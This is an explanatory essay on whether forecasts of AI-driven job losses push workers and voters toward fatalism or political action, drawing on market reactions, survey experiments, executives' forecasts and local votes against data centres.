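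According to Oninvest, Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, told Bloomberg that investors had already been anxious and that he would not have made the essay free if he had known shares would react. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip might be the first in the market to be partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

A price fall like this shows that people who trade shares changed their minds, or thought that others would. It is little evidence that the forecast is right, because the essay contained few new facts, but it allows a rough estimate of how seriously investors took the essay. In the scenario the S&P 500 falls 38 percent from about 8,000, which would leave it 28 percent below its level before the essay appeared. If the essay caused the whole 1 percent drop, and investors' other expectations stayed the same, they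 would have raised their estimate of the chance of such a crash by about 4 percentage points. After Tuesday's recovery, only about 1 point of that increase would have remained.

The direct cost to the economy was also small. Companies in the S&P 500 were worth about $60 trillion, so a 1 percent fall erased some $600 billion on paper. By a common rule of thumb, households cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If the fall had lasted, they would have spent about $18 billion less a year, equal to 0.06 percent of American output.

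A lasting fall in particular shares could do more harm. In the essay, software companies whose shares have dropped 40 to 60 percent face boards that demand answers, so they cut staff and spend the savings on AI. In that case, investors' fear of automation would speed up automation. Some companies' shares had already fallen a long way by February 2026. Shares in the data provider FactSet were down almost 31 percent for the year, even after rising 6 percent on the Tuesday when Anthropic announced a tool that lets customers bring FactSet's data into Claude.

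## Whether warnings lead to resignation or to action

Voters respond to forecasts more slowly than investors, who can act within a day, but voters can change the rules that decide who gains from AI, for example by adopting the taxes on capital that Trammell and Patel propose. A warning about an AI divide could lead voters to demand new rules that help prevent it. It could also convince them that nothing can be done, and the divide might then grow even if nobody spent or hired any less.

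### If the outcome seems fixed

In 2018 Stephane Kasriel, chief executive of the freelancing platform Upwork, argued in Axios' *Robots could be a self-fulfilling nightmare* that if everyone is convinced robots will take over, nobody has a reason to invest in training workers. Workers would then lack the skills they need, and unemployment and inequality would rise as forecast.

Ryan Khurana extended the argument to employers a year later, in Palladium's *The Threat of Automation Is a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He argued that companies automate because they believe all the large companies are doing it, and that they treat every failure as temporary. Tesla relied so heavily on robots to build its Model 3 that production fell far behind schedule. Even if the machines work poorly, managers may already have split jobs into small, measurable tasks to suit them, and can then give those tasks to low-paid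 freelancers. Khurana also wrote that assuming jobs will vanish distracts people from labour rights and competition law.

The economist Maximilian Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, argues that enthusiasts and pessimists both wrongly treat AI's arrival as inevitable. Developers build AI systems to maximise something measurable, and whoever controls the data, compute, expertise and energy chooses what that is. For example, an employer can use AI to reject job applicants who seem likely to join a union. Kasy wants the people affected by such choices to have a say in them, but voters in countries without frontier developers would have little say.

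A gloomy forecast does not have to make people passive. Suppose a union asks office workers to pay $300 in dues for a campaign that could win each member $15,000 in severance pay. Joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 2 percent, so a worker who gives the campaign only a one in ten chance should still join. She should stay out only if she thinks failure is almost certain. But a campaign with few members is weak, so it will fail if enough workers believe it cannot succeed.

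People who think the outcome is fixed can still try to end up on the winning side, like the people in their twenties who told Sun they chose their jobs to escape the underclass. Such choices are weak evidence of fatalism, though, because even people who are optimistic about politics may buy shares and leave the campaigning to others. Someone who puts $1,000 into shares keeps the whole gain, while someone who gives $1,000 to a campaign for better laws shares the benefit with everyone.

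### The case for sounding the alarm

The opposite argument is that people prepare only for dangers they have heard about. In 1962, when many Americans feared automation, Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act to retrain workers displaced by machines. The fear probably caused the law, but the law does not explain why mass unemployment never arrived. The tax cut of 1964 and military spending did far more to create jobs.

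James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, thinks such alarms do harm. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he argues that exaggerated fear can lead to laws that stifle the economy and hurt poorer people most. He lists past panics that came to nothing, such as the New Republic's announcement in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine. That example partly works against him, because fear of famine helped prevent it. India's wheat harvest rose by more than half between 1965 and 1970, largely because farmers planted new high-yielding varieties, which scientists and governments had promoted partly because they feared hunger.

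Playing down a risk can also do harm. Khurana wrote in 2019 that AI would probably never replace people completely on complex tasks. It still has not, but models now beat professionals on most of the set tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, and employment of young people in the most exposed occupations has fallen well behind. A student who relied on his forecast would have seen little reason to avoid those occupations.

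### Testing warnings on voters

Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 American workers aged 24 to 54 in the spring of 2022. On average, the workers put their chance of losing their job to automation within ten years at 35 percent. The researchers then told half of them the average estimate for their occupation from an earlier survey of workers. This was bad news for people whose own estimate was lower and good news for those whose estimate was higher.

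The worst news, a figure at least 50 points above a worker's own estimate, raised the average income tax rate that workers favoured by 4 percentage points, roughly doubled the basic income they wanted, and raised their stated likelihood of joining a union by 9 points. But it did not make them more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation, so they looked to the government and unions for protection instead of adapting on their own.

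In a sign of resignation, the share of workers who planned not to vote in the next presidential election also rose, by 5.1 points for every 100 points of bad news. Few people get news that bad. By the same calculation, a warning 20 points worse than a worker's own estimate would raise the share planning not to vote by 1 point and the likelihood of joining a union by 1.3 points.

A larger experiment suggests that softer messages discourage political action more than gloomy ones. In the autumn of 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, showed people in the United States, Germany and Italy one of three versions of a statement by an invented politician. The optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers, and the balanced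 one combined the two. In total, 11,418 people took part, including a control group that read no statement.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Give job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | – | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No significant change |

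The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want political action but no more willing to sign a petition on Change.org. Only about 3 percent of all participants signed one. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of them again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had vanished. A single statement is a weak test, but the result counts against the idea that a gloomy story by itself makes people give up.

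Making the danger seem closer adds little to a warning's effect. In an experiment by Menon and Baobao Zhang, people read different dates for when AI would threaten jobs. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) reports that none of the dates changed support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about losing work, and UC Merced suggests that readers may have found it more believable than the others. People may find early dates more believable now than they did in 2024.

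Telling people that inequality is unfair may do more to build support for redistribution than telling them their jobs are at risk. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2021), Jeffrey reported that support for redistribution stayed the same or fell when people learned that their jobs were vulnerable. When people also read arguments that the resulting inequality was unfair, support for several redistributive policies rose, especially among the more educated. This conflicts with Golin and Rauh's finding that bad news was enough. The size of the shock may explain the difference, since Golin and Rauh found the largest effects among people whose news was far worse than they expected.

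The effect of warnings also depends on the kind of policy. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which watching videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation changed workers' support for restrictive policies, such as taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that scientific information about the likely effects of automation reduced Americans' and Germans' concerns, but moved their demands on government in opposite directions, depending on what each person had believed before.

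None of these experiments told people that the outcome was inevitable, so they do not test the strict form of the fatalism argument. The closest evidence may be an experiment reported in PsyPost, in which some people read an article about robots taking over human jobs and others read one that dismissed robots as a fad. According to PsyPost, people respond to this kind of threat by seeking comfort in unequal social structures. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, records both people's opinions and whether they opt in to training.

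### Executives who warn about their own products

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known forecasts of job losses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, traces how they changed:

| Date | Amodei's position |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years |
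| January 2026 | AI is a general substitute for human labour and could create a lasting underclass |
| May 2026 | If AI does 90 percent of a job, people do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive |
| June 2026 | Large and lasting job losses may be an "intrinsic property" of the technology |

The May 2026 position is the only optimistic one, and it depends on demand. If AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, they all keep their jobs only if clients want ten times as much legal work. If clients want only five times as much, half the lawyers are no longer needed. Amodei's forecasts in May and June therefore differ partly in how much more work people will buy when it becomes cheap.

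Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, went further in early 2026. A Fortune headline summarised his forecast as AI automating all white-collar work within 18 months, or by the second half of 2027. Amodei's 2025 forecast runs until May 2030, and it will be hard to refute even then because he said only that it "could" happen.

So far the data do not show what either man predicted. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had not had a significant effect on the American job market. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He pointed out that every occupation on the US Labor Department's list includes tasks that Claude does not handle. These figures are compatible with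 the gap among young workers that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because graduates who settle for worse jobs are not counted as unemployed.

*How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic went on to outline three levels of disruption. Losing one in five white-collar jobs within four years would be severe, but it is a different measure from losing half of entry-level jobs, so the two figures do not show whether Anthropic has become more or less pessimistic.

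The computer scientist Cal Newport calls such warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this because less cautious companies also make trucks. He argues that if AI executives believe their warnings, they should stop building the technology and try to make their rivals stop too. If they don't, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich shareholders. He wants AI companies to explain the benefits and drawbacks of what they sell, as ordinary makers of consumer products do.

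Newport leaves out a third possibility. An executive may believe that AI will cause harm and that rivals would build it anyway, so that stopping alone would achieve little. In that case only a law could restrain everyone, and voters will not demand one unless somebody warns them. Amodei gives a similar reason for speaking. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 he denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he wanted policymakers and companies to have the best chance to adapt. A reader of Newport's essay made the related point that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their products were dangerous and hid it. If AI leaders expect harm, staying silent would be worse than raising alarm. Shiller's appeal to them to stop telling frightening stories is therefore more persuasive when their forecasts are exaggerated than when they are honest.

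Any company that wants to keep building could use its rivals as an excuse. A better test of sincerity is whether it supports rules that would cost it money. Amodei has asked governments to tax AI companies to pay for a basic income (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*, 2026) and to reward employers for keeping staff. This is some evidence that he means what he says, although a tax on every AI company would not disadvantage Anthropic against its rivals. Anthropic also committed $200 million of its own money, a little over $1 for each American worker.

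The executives' motives are little help in judging whether their forecasts are right, because the same motive, selling shares, has been used to explain both gloom and optimism. Edroso suggested that gloomy talk might impress investors before a share sale. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) cites Business Insider as saying that executives including Amodei and Sam Altman began to talk more about AI's benefits because their companies were preparing to sell shares.

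Resignation may depend more on how executives present a forecast than on the number in it. Calling job losses an intrinsic property of AI makes them sound unavoidable. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* instead proposes a response to each scenario. If unemployment reached 10 percent, the company would prioritize larger unemployment benefits and extra help for the worst-hit industries. If it rose to unprecedented levels, the government would need new taxes and ways to share the revenue widely, possibly including a basic income. Golin and Rauh's results suggest that frightened workers would listen to such proposals, since bad news increased their support for government help.

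### What fear has produced so far

The clearest political reaction to AI so far is against data centres. On 3 November 2026 voters in 10 American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by a CNBC count that Political Wire reported, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution as the opponents' main reasons. These are ordinary objections to a large industrial site, and many towns would probably have voted the same way even if nobody had predicted an AI underclass.

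Fear for jobs may still have added some votes against data centres. PsyPost reports that people who see AI as a threat prefer policies that delay or stop job losses, and voting against a data centre is one of the few direct ways to slow AI. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar towns that differ in how much people worry about their jobs.

In Congress, the main proposals also have little to do with a divide. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills to regulate frontier AI that would each let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced in November 2025 is more clearly connected to the fear of job losses. It would make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would give researchers better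 data, though an employer could still blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. The bill would not redistribute anything.

Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the real backlash has not started. This is plausible while unemployment is low, because most people who fear for their jobs still have them. Drawing on their survey and on parties' programmes and social media posts, Battiston and colleagues suggest that politicians also hesitate because nobody knows who will lose most from AI, so parties do not know whom to promise help. Political statements about AI also moved people towards moderate positions, which makes the topic less useful to parties that want to divide voters. In earlier research that they cite, candidates who promised to protect workers from automation gained less support than those who promised protection from offshoring.

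Yet in a survey described in Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, a plurality of Americans wanted every citizen to own an equal share of robots and AI systems. They also preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income, so the public may not want the remedy that AI executives mention most often. Expectations already differ by income. In an August 2026 poll reported by Semafor, 40 percent of workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19 percent of those earning under $50,000.

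The votes against data centres do not affect ownership, and they could widen the access divide. If enough towns refuse to host data centres, compute will become scarcer and tokens more expensive. Large companies already get tokens first when supplies run short, according to Frazier, so people on free plans would probably lose access before those companies did.
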